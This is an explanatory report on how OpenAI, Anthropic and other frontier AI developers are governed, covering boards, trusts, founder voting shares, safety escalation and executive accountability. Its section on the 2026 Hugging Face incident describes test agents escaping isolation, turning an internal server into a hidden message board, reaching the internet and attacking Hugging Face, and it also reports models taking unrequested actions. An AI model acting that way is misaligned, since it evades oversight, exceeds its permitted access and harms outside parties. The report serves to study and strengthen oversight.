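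The Foundation controls the commercial company through a separate class of shares that only it holds. Its 26% stake would not normally be enough, because Microsoft, the employees and the other investors could outvote it together. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, the separate shares give the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the commercial company's directors, and also the power to remove them. The memorandum does not describe the removal power as exclusive, so the company's charter could let someone else remove directors too. The commercial company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell most of its assets or, with some exceptions, create new shares that can vote for directors.

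Under the agreement, the commercial company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions. Their balancing duty does not apply to those decisions.

The power to stop a launch belongs to the Safety and Security Committee, a board committee within the Foundation. The agreement gives it an "effective approval right" over the commercial company's actions on safety and security. It can require safeguards and halt a release, even if the model is below the risk thresholds in OpenAI's own framework. So in the hypothetical case, the committee could hold back the model without showing that anyone had broken a rule. However, OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security", and outsiders don't know whether the approval right covers, for example, a risky internal test.

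Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. The agreement bars the committee's chair from the commercial company's board, but lets him attend that board's meetings and receive the information its members regularly get. When OpenAI reorganised, he was the only Foundation director who was not also a director of the commercial company. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, pointed out that this overlap undermines the Foundation's power to hire and fire. If the Foundation's directors thought the commercial board had put profit before safety, nearly all of them would have to remove themselves from it.

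The attorneys general required OpenAI to reduce the overlap slightly. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the condition that at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must be off the commercial board within a year. OpenAI took most of the year to comply, and in that time it appointed two other directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Both run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigned against the reorganisation.

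The second Foundation-only director is Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI and was later one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. He joined in September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline. He sits on the safety committee and observes the commercial board without a vote. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He does not think that OpenAI or the rest of the industry is on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. His appointment is the main change to the committee in 2026, and management would be unlikely to choose him if it wanted launches approved faster.

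The Foundation's directors still choose their own successors, so the attorneys general are the only outsiders with any power over them. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a change of mission or a reduction in its right to appoint directors. It must also give notice of material changes to the committee's authority. These notice requirements don't give California a veto, although an attorney general who objected could go to court. Neither side can end the agreement alone. But the Foundation's board may decide to give up its special shares, and the Foundation would then lose most of its control.

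### Anthropic's trust, founders and employees

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed before its listing in November 2026, describes a "novel capital and corporate governance structure" in which a Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes a majority of the directors, currently four of seven. All voting shareholders together elect the other three, but the founders hold most of the votes.

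The trust has places for five trustees, who may not hold a financial interest in Anthropic. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) names the four who were serving in October: Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Trustees serve one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that sitting trustees choose new ones by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. It also reports that one of the trust's four board seats needs an additional approval, so the trust may be able to freely fill only three seats, one short of a majority.

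The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's founders had no extra votes before the listing. They now control a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters but no claim on profits. Ordinary shares carry the other 49.9%, so the founders can outvote all other shareholders combined on these matters. Issuing more stock does not dilute their majority. Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Together, these make up roughly a tenth of the company by Lichtenberg's figures, although each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake.

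A company owned by seven of the founders holds the special share. The seven are Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and chair of the board; Tom Brown; Jack Clark; Jared Kaplan; Sam McCandlish; and Christopher Olah. Any four of them decide how the share votes (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If no majority of them can agree, the share's votes split in the same proportion as the ordinary shareholders' votes, for example 60 to 40, so they decide the outcome. The share disappears once the founders' company has included fewer than three of the seven for 90 days.

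Anthropic's two biggest commercial backers, Amazon and Google, held 14.6% and 13.4% of the company after the listing, by Zinner's account. Their shares carry no vote on general matters, so they cannot elect directors.

Employees other than the founders have their own class of shares, which have no claim on profits and can vote only on limited matters. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes these matters as specified protections. Employees who join a rival lose their shares, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

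### Removing a chief executive

At Anthropic, four of the seven directors can vote to dismiss Dario Amodei. He and his sister are both directors, and the founders control the only other seat that the trust can't fill. If those three directors voted to keep him, all four of the trust's directors would have to vote against him, so one who was absent or unsure could save his job. The trustees could replace a reluctant director, though one seat requires the additional approval. With four trustees in office, three would be enough to do this if they choose directors by majority vote, as they choose each other.

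An empty seat makes it much harder for the trust's directors to outvote the others. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found that one of the trust's four seats was vacant in early October, which left three directors on each side. The charter then in force let the chief executive break ties. Read literally, it would have let him cast the deciding vote on his own dismissal, although a court might well have objected. Trustees therefore have to fill vacancies quickly if they want to keep an effective majority.

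Even a successful vote would not end Amodei's involvement in the company, because the founders could re-elect him as a director. He would then attend every board meeting with his successor.

At OpenAI, the commercial company's board can dismiss Altman by an ordinary majority, and the Foundation can replace that board if it won't act. The votes to remove him would be easier to gather than at Anthropic because neither Altman nor any other founder holds special voting shares. But nearly all the directors who would decide joined after the previous board fired Altman in November 2023, and they know that he returned within days and that most of the directors who fired him lost their seats.

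### Stopping a release

OpenAI's safety committee has explicit power to halt a release, and Anthropic has no obvious equivalent. Anthropic's board could order management to hold back a model, because a Delaware board has authority over the whole business, but nothing seems to require management to ask the board first. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus that such decisions go to the board.

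Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss magazine's version of a Wall Street Journal report, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. According to Popular AI, the prospectus denies the trustees authority over daily management and strategy, so any such power must be narrow. If Anthropic's managers wanted to launch the hypothetical model with a failure rate of one in fifty, the trustees could advise against it. They could also replace the directors with people who would stop it, but this would probably take weeks, while a launch takes a day.

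At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive acts first. OpenAI's committee can halt a release only if it knows about it, and Anthropic's directors can vote on one only if they put it on the agenda. How release decisions normally reach them is a separate question from who wins the vote.

### Weakening the trust

When Anthropic's trust began in 2023, a sufficiently large majority of stockholders could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes this power as "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees. The required majority was to grow as the technology became more powerful.

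This rule worried people who wanted the trust to be a real check, partly because they could not read it. According to loops, by October 2026 the company's charter had no provision for shareholders to override the trust. Converting the trust's special share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and large majorities of several share classes. Any way of dissolving the trust therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was still secret. Rijo found that Anthropic has since filed that agreement and the founders' agreement with its prospectus, so outsiders can now read the terms.

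Since the listing, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing. Public shareholders apparently cannot do so alone, and neither can the founders, so the employees have the swing vote.

That weakness is serious. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive, and their only leverage was the threat of leaving. If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei and Anthropic's employees reacted the same way, they would also have votes. The rule that takes voting shares away from people who join a competitor would not help the trust, because employees could threaten to leave and vote before they did. On the other hand, Anthropic has hired many people who care a great deal about safety. If the founders wanted to weaken the trust to speed up a dangerous launch, those employees could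 stop them by refusing to go along.

The trust could also weaken without a vote. Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees, and those trustees' successors choose the next ones. A group that picks agreeable colleagues for ten years may lose the will to oppose management. Mowshowitz thinks the trust already resembles a good governance body more than an AI safety body, and the backgrounds of the four current trustees support his view. They have run large institutions and advised governments, but none is best known for work on the risks of advanced AI.

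On paper, OpenAI's safety committee is easier to weaken. The Foundation's board created it and can change its members. The board can also change the committee's authority if it notifies the attorney general. A hostile board would not need consent from OpenAI's employees, investors or founders to do either.

### Founder control at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

Other frontier developers have no trust or nonprofit above the board. Their founders hold shares with extra votes, so they can elect every director while owning much less than half of the company. xAI came under this structure most recently, when SpaceX acquired it. Elon Musk founded both companies. The voting shares below are approximate, and Anthropic is included for comparison.

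| Company | Who holds the special votes | Share of general votes | Who could remove the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Just over 50% (2025) | The board, which Page and Brin can replace |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 60% (2025) | The board, but Zuckerberg is chief executive and can replace it |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | About 79% (before its listing) | The board, but Musk is chief executive and can replace it |
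| Anthropic | Seven founders, acting by majority | 50.1% | Four of seven directors, whom the trust appoints |

Alphabet differs from Meta and SpaceX because its founders no longer run it. Page and Brin could dismiss the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, if they thought he was taking reckless risks with AI. The board of Meta or SpaceX would have to discipline the person who elects it. Meta's outside shareholders have repeatedly backed proposals for one vote per share, but Zuckerberg's votes have defeated them each time.

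Founders can also change a company's commitments quickly. Musk set up xAI as a public benefit corporation in 2023, and the company dropped that status in 2024, well before it became part of SpaceX. A comparable change at OpenAI would need the Foundation's consent and 21 days' notice to California.

Investors mostly tolerate founder control. Fifteen of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Ritter also found that, among technology companies that listed since 1980, those with more than one class beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4. The stock market is therefore unlikely to force founders to give up their votes, though these returns don't measure safety.

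### The case for these designs

Supporters of founder control argue that it lets a company lose money on purpose. An ordinary listed company that delayed its best model for six months might face a campaign by investors to replace the board. Anthropic's investors could run the same campaign and still lose the vote. Anthropic argues, in a passage Wise quotes, that the seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Founder control protects safety only if the founders want to be careful, because their votes would also keep careless founders in charge.

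The trust and the Foundation are supposed to cover that second possibility, and there is some evidence that they have an effect in practice. In October 2025, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the OpenAI nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). But Kolter later testified, during the trial of Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the safety committee had twice formally requested that OpenAI delay a model. He said the committee's requests for more information had also caused delays on many other occasions, and that nobody had objected.

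Not For Private Gain, a critic of OpenAI's restructuring, described the final structure in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) as contrary to the nonprofit's mission but a substantial improvement on the first plan. The group particularly valued the rule that directors must put the mission first in safety decisions, which no other large developer is known to have.

Anthropic's trust has also gained power on schedule, if not smoothly. The company had promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board, and in April 2026 it announced that this had happened with the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Kingston, a business ethics professor who follows the trust, answered "Kinda" to the question of whether it really elects a majority. By October there was the vacancy. Still, if Anthropic had wanted the trust to have no real power,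 it could have found reasons to wait until after the listing.

### The case that they fail under pressure

Critics point first to OpenAI's board in November 2023, which had more formal independence than any frontier developer's board has now. It chose its own members, had no investors on it, and could dismiss anyone by majority vote. That month it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but agreed to reinstate him four days later.

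Jesse Fried, a corporate governance scholar, considers OpenAI's present structure from the investors' side. He told Fortune (2026) that its directors are not really more constrained than they were in 2023, so a future board could again act against the business. He cites the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, where an independent board with authority over the social mission ended up in open conflict with the corporate owner. He doesn't expect OpenAI's current board to do anything drastic soon, and according to the article, Altman himself chose its members. The same facts would discourage someone who wants directors to stand up to management, because although the directors have the legal power to do so, the person they oversee had a large part in choosing them.

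Money could also sway the safety committee's members. The Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, so a 10% fall in the company's value would cost the Foundation about $20 billion. The committee must ignore this when it decides on a release, but its members also help run the Foundation, which plans to give the money away. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the settlement is stronger than earlier proposals, but says of directors who sit on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

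Anthropic's backers can pressure the company even without votes. According to Zinner, Google still had $10 billion of conditional financing to provide after the listing. Anthropic's agreements with Google also include revenue targets, which Anthropic has redacted. If the board held back a profitable model, the company might miss a target and lose some of the money. Zinner found no sign that any supplier had used such rights to influence Anthropic, and the $117 billion Anthropic expected to net from selling shares makes it less dependent on its suppliers for now.

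The more immediate weakness is the capacity of OpenAI's committee to oversee the business. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them. The group raised this after OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June and decided they did not need to stop it. They resumed testing on 7 July, three days after agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI has since given the committee oversight of the investigation, but has not said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings while it could still have demanded a halt.

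Defenders could answer that 2023 was an unusually hard test, because dismissing a popular chief executive without explanation is about the most provocative thing a board can do. A committee that postpones a launch asks much less of employees and investors. The staff keep their jobs and shares, and the chief executive can blame the committee for the delay. Kolter's testimony gives this argument limited support, but OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. If the delays lasted only a few days each, they would not show whether the company would accept a six-month delay while a competitor took its customers.

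## How safety information and decisions reach the board

A tester at an AI company might log thousands of attempts to get dangerous help from a model. Her manager reads a report on them, the chief executive reads a summary of the report, and the directors may see one slide. Directors who have the power to halt a launch will use it only if that slide includes findings that justify doing so.

### From a test result to the boardroom

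Frontier developers usually have a specialist team that tests new models for dangerous capabilities, tries to defeat their safeguards, and reports its findings. The people who built the model then respond, often with fair points, for example that a bug inflated the score. A group of senior staff weighs both sides and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a deputy decides. The directors may be told before the decision, after it, or not at all.

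A bad result can look less serious by the time it reaches the board, even if no one lies. Each author shortens the document, and caveats are the easiest thing to cut. Managers also like to understand a problem before they report it to their superiors, and understanding a new problem can take weeks.

Fixed rules help safety information reach the board. Testers shouldn't report to whoever is in charge of the launch. Anyone who disputes a result should write a separate note rather than change the testers' report. The deadline for reporting a result to the next person up the management chain should run from the day of the test, even if no one can explain the result yet.

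### Who decides at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is made up of leaders from across the company. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's main safety framework, the group recommends safeguards, the chief executive or someone he designates approves or rejects its recommendations, and the board's safety committee oversees those decisions. The group can recommend anything from approving a launch to more testing or stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The board's safety committee can overrule the chief executive, but a launch does not normally need the committee's approval.

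A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, sets out how the company meets Californian and European law. It requires a written justification for accepting a model's remaining risk, including the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Directors would find this useful because they would know in advance when to reconsider, but the framework doesn't require that they receive it. Material changes to the framework go to the safety committee "for oversight", which is weaker than requiring the committee's approval.

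Under Anthropic's 2025 safety framework, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the framework, decided whether to deploy a model. Before going ahead with a deployment, they had to share their decision, the model's capabilities report and any internal or outside feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Changes to the framework needed approval from the board, which had to consult the trust first. Anthropic rewrote the framework around regular risk reports in February 2026, and some of these steps may have changed.

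Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, so a test result must pass through more levels to reach the parent company's board. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council reviewed the response plan when a model reached a warning threshold, but the framework gave Alphabet's directors no role.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that most safety frameworks promise some kind of internal oversight, but at these three companies managers make the ordinary release decision. Anthropic's 2025 rule was the clearest about when directors must hear of that decision. It required notice beforehand but set no minimum period, so an hour's notice could be enough.

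### The three lines model

Most listed companies, and banks especially, divide risk management into three roles called the three lines. The first line is the managers who make and sell the product, and they are responsible for the risks it creates. The second line is a separate risk function that helps, monitors and challenges those managers. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the first two are doing their jobs and reports to the board.

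Suppose a developer's test for biological weapons skills is too easy, so every model passes. The research managers who rely on the test should notice. If they don't, the risk function should, since part of its job is to question convenient results. If the risk function has approved the same test for two years without trying a harder one, internal audit should tell the directors.

Banks had all three lines of defense before the 2008 financial crisis, and many failed anyway. In 2013 a British parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded that the model had promoted a "wholly misplaced sense of security", because responsibilities had blurred and risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people making money. Schuett acknowledges critics of the model but notes that nobody has worked out a more careful alternative.

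AI developers have parts of this structure. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group looks like a second line, but it is made up of company leaders, some of whom may run teams that build the models. In 2024, Anthropic gave the job of Responsible Scaling Officer to Jared Kaplan, a founder and its chief science officer. He knew the models well, but he was also checking research that he helped lead.

### Internal audit and the chief risk officer

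Schuett gives several reasons for frontier AI developers to have internal audit. Dangerous capabilities can appear unpredictably, and testers may miss them. Once a model is released, it is hard to stop it from causing harm, and similar models spread quickly. The risks are hard to assess, and developers do not seem to follow best practice in governing them. An auditor can do little about the first few problems but quite a lot about how a company governs risk. For example, she could find that the company never acts on the results of a certain test, or that a required review happens after the decision it is supposed to inform.

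An internal audit in Schuett's sense must be done by a team that answers to the board, so a research team's examination of its own model does not qualify, however thorough it is.

The evidence on internal audit comes from other industries. Schuett cites studies that link it to stronger controls, better fraud prevention and lower perceived risk. These are associations, and well-run companies may be more likely to hire good auditors. A fall in *perceived* risk could even be a bad sign. There is also no agreed standard for a safe model that auditors could check against, as there is for a correct invoice.

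That makes the last of Schuett's three limits, the auditors' ability to spot bad practice, the most serious at an AI developer. An auditor with a finance background could confirm that a test took place and that the right people signed it, but miss that the test was too easy. Hiring auditors from the research teams would help but make capture by management more likely. The remaining limit is that audits slow the company down, though a company that releases a model every few months can probably spare a few days for one. Schuett describes internal audit as an obvious first step that may not be enough.

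A chief risk officer runs the second line. American rules require large banks to have one who reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, so that the chief executive can't keep unwelcome information from the board. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that, in the financial crisis, American banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did better than those whose chief risk officer reported to the chief executive. Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for most of 2022 and collapsed in March 2023, although it had taken on many of its worst risks while it still had one.

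The argument for a chief risk officer at an AI developer is that responsibility for risk is divided among executives. One handles cybersecurity, another dangerous capabilities and a third legal compliance, so a problem that falls between them may be no one's responsibility. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does not list a chief risk officer among the officers who can propose changes to it. Those it lists include the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer and the chief compliance officer.

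A head of safety often builds the safeguards and then has to tell the board whether they work, so a company that has one may still need a chief risk officer. Appointing a chief risk officer could, however, lead research managers to stop worrying about risk because it is in somebody else's job title. Companies can reduce that danger by keeping the first line, including research managers, responsible for its own risks and having the chief risk officer check them.

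### Responsibility under the EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI turns much of this into rules. The code is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and Meta refused.

Its chapter on safety covers "systemic risks", meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models, and divides responsibility for them inside a company into four parts:

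- **Oversight** belongs to a committee of the board or another suitable independent body.
- **Ownership** belongs to the executives whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research, who can pass parts of it down to their managers.
- **Support and monitoring** belongs to at least one senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development.
- **Assurance** belongs to someone such as a head of internal audit, who tells the overseeing body whether the company's risk management is adequate.

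A company can use a different arrangement but must show that it meets the code's general requirement. Signatories must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and let employees challenge decisions about risk.

The ban on combining monitoring with research is the hardest part for an AI developer to meet, because the people who understand the models best usually work in research. A company would have to move one of these researchers out of model development and into monitoring.

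OpenAI meets the oversight requirement through a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, which provides its models in the EU. The subsidiary's directors oversee systemic risk "for EU purposes". They may be able to keep a model out of Europe, but they would struggle to question a training run in California, and the parent company can normally replace them. The published framework is a summary and does not name the executive who monitors risk or the person who provides assurance, though the full version may.

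### One escalation, with dates

To see how long these steps take, suppose the company in the earlier hypothetical launch plans to release its model on Monday 15 March 2027 and has a written deadline for each one.

- Monday 1 March: A tester makes 400 attempts to get help with a biological weapon, and the safeguards fail in 20 of them. She files the result that evening in a log that the model team and the chief risk officer can both read.
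- Wednesday 3 March: The model team replies that her prompts were unrealistic. Both notes stay in the file. The chief risk officer has different staff run 1,000 new attempts, and the safeguards fail in 52. The true rate is probably between 4% and 7%.
- Thursday 4 March: A review group of seven senior staff votes five to two to postpone the launch.
- Friday 5 March: The chief executive decides to launch anyway with extra monitoring. Because he has overruled the group, the chief risk officer must tell the chair of the board's safety committee within 24 hours and attach the testers' report.
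- Tuesday 9 March: The committee meets, hears the head of safety without the chief executive in the room, and forbids the launch until the failure rate is below one in two hundred.

The committee also has to decide what evidence would prove that. Testers who see no failures in 600 fresh attempts can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 0.5%. A hundred clean attempts would only rule out rates above about 3%. If the committee doesn't set a standard of evidence, the chief executive can come back in a week with a hundred clean attempts and plausibly claim to have met the condition.

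The process takes eight days and leaves six to spare. If the second test had taken a week longer and the committee had waited for its next scheduled meeting, the model would have launched first without anyone breaking a rule. The deadline for telling the chair therefore matters more than the quality of the final report, which can follow later.

### What a board report should contain

The committee needs more than the failure rate when it meets on 9 March. A useful report would include the items below.

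| Item | What the report might contain in this case |
|---|---|
| Results against thresholds | The framework requires safeguards that reliably block help with biological weapons. They failed in 52 of 1,000 attempts. |
| Uncertainty | The true rate is probably 4% to 7%. Testers tried only English prompts. |
| Dissent | Two of the seven reviewers would launch now. Their reasons are attached in their own words. |
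| Exceptions | Forty employees have used the model without safeguards since 8 February, under a waiver from the head of research. |
| Incidents | On 19 February the model tried to reach a blocked server. It failed, and staff stopped the run three hours later. |
| Overdue fixes | A gap in the activity logs was due for repair by 31 January. The head of infrastructure has not given a new date. |

Managers are most likely to leave exceptions and overdue fixes out of board reports, because each seems minor and someone senior is usually to blame. Directors also learn the most from these items over time. One late fix means little, but if the same fix is overdue in four consecutive reports, that suggests nobody expects the board to ask about it.

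The report should use the same format at every meeting so that a missing row stands out. It should be short, with the testers' full report attached for directors who want to check the summary. Company lawyers may prefer a vaguer report, since shareholders can sometimes obtain the papers directors received. But a vague report also leaves directors with less evidence that they did their job.

### The Hugging Face incident

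In July 2026, AI agents broke out of OpenAI's test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were being tested on whether they could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Those that got stuck looked for the answers elsewhere. They turned an internal server for software downloads into a message board, shared what they found, and used flaws in the server to reach the internet. Around 1,200 agents used the message board and around 700 took part in the attack, according to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026).

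The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied some of its private data. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes how Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. Booth says the breach was serious but its immediate consequences were limited.

OpenAI had several chances to intervene before the attack on Hugging Face. It writes in its technical report on the incident that in late May, about six weeks before the attack, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and other agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to.

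On 27 June, the staff on call traced a security alert to the test and let the test continue. By then they had also worked out that agents were using the server to leave each other messages and as a route through the network. This was the most important fact about the situation, but the staff apparently did not pass it on. OpenAI has not published their reasons for letting the test continue.

The agents' activity crashed the server on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered that someone had gained administrator-level control of it, so they took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the flaw they had found. Other staff had seen the message board in May and June, but the leaders of the response did not know about it or understand its significance. Testing resumed on 7 July. By 8 July, agents were back on the internet and had built a new message board, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into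 Hugging Face.

The information existed inside OpenAI but was spread across three groups of people. Part of the problem was probably how OpenAI classified the incident. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first understood it mainly as a security problem, and only later as a case of models pursuing goals nobody had given them. A security engineer who finds a compromised server will naturally repair it, while an alignment researcher would have been more likely to ask why the model was attacking the server and to expect it to try again.

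Another warning did reach senior executives, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Months before the incident, two employees emailed them that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no safeguards in response. OpenAI told the newspaper that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

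OpenAI's own findings support the two employees on the main point. Its monitoring system, which reads models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, was not running on these tests. The company concludes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

Some OpenAI staff had raised concerns about security practices before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026). Employees said the president, Greg Brockman, and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Sam Altman was not closely involved (凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a Chinese account of the New York Times report).

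The two kinds of warning failed for different reasons and need different remedies. The sightings in May and June were not reported to senior enough people, and a rule that any escape from isolation must be reported to a named executive within hours might have fixed this. The emails reached executives who had the authority to act but who chose speed instead, so better reporting to management would not have helped. The employees needed someone outside the management chain, such as an internal auditor or a risk officer, who could take the complaint to the safety committee.

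All this looks easier in hindsight than it was. A large company gets many security alerts, most of them harmless, and directors who received every one would soon stop reading them. But an alert that an AI system has got around its isolation and is communicating with other copies of itself should count as serious under almost any sorting rule.

### OpenAI's pauses and staged reviews

OpenAI stopped or slowed its own work several times in 2026. Before it disclosed the Hugging Face incident, it had suspended staff access to a model built to work on problems for long periods, because the model was taking actions users had not asked for. The company's tests before internal deployment had missed this behaviour. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reported in July that some staff could use the model again under closer monitoring.

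In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the highest danger level for hacking in the company's framework.

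The same announcement changed how staff respond to alerts. If monitors detect that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams together. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule would have required the staff on call on 27 June to justify continuing the test, when they had apparently needed a reason to stop it. Paging all three teams also makes it less likely that a security engineer will deal with an alignment problem alone. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

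Later in August, OpenAI promised to specify which warnings staff must pass on, which teams must handle them, and who may halt a run or allow it to resume. In September it disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

The new controls did not isolate models well enough to prevent another failure. In September a research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The pause shows that the company had become more willing to stop than it was in July, when it restarted tests within three days of discovering that someone had taken control of a server.

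During that pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, which argues from evidence that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI called this standard an aspiration and accepted that AI developers cannot yet match those industries' rigour.

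OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's lifecycle into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a review before the model moves to the next stage. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

The reviews before internal use cover models that a pre-release review would miss. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, for example, was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. But it escaped while still in testing, so a review at the end of the research stage would also have come too late. During that stage, OpenAI relies on isolation, monitoring and the safety documentation it has started to develop.

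The directors' role in this is less clear. OpenAI's August report describes the safety committee as providing independent oversight, and the company has handled its response to the incident through its normal safety governance. But the four parts of its planned protocol for such incidents cover triggers, escalation, the teams involved and decision rights, and none includes a deadline for telling the committee. OpenAI could easily add one, for example by having staff notify the committee's chair within a day whenever they halt a run because of a model's behaviour, or receive a top-level alert and decide to let the run continue.

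## Personal consequences for executives

Months before the Hugging Face incident, two OpenAI employees warned senior executives about poor monitoring, but the executives put the release schedule first. They faced little personal risk in doing so. Officers owe their company a duty of oversight, but claims under it rarely succeed, and regulators usually fine companies rather than their officers. Tsetis (2026) calls such fines "just another line item" in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*. Tsetis, who invests in Anthropic and xAI, says the risk of personal liability kept him awake at night when he ran a hair growth supplement company.

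Some historical evidence suggests that managers behave differently when their own money is at risk. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, studied bankers in New England in the 1870s, when new state laws put a wife's property out of reach of her husband's creditors. Bankers who married after the change had less to lose if their bank failed, and their banks borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression that followed. These were small banks, though, and a fine would matter less to a billionaire than household wealth did to these managers.

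The four main ways to hold a named executive accountable for safety are a signed certification, a regulator with power over named managers, pay that depends on safety, and dismissal.

### Signing for the accounts

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the energy trader Enron and the telephone company WorldCom turned out to have published false accounts. Their chief executives said they had not known, and the act makes that excuse harder to use.

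The chief executive and finance chief of a listed company certify in every quarterly and annual report that they have read it, that to their knowledge it contains no important falsehood or misleading omission, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They also accept responsibility for internal controls, and certify that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses in those controls and any fraud by managers. This last certification would be the most useful at an AI company, because an executive who hid such problems from the board would have signed a false statement.

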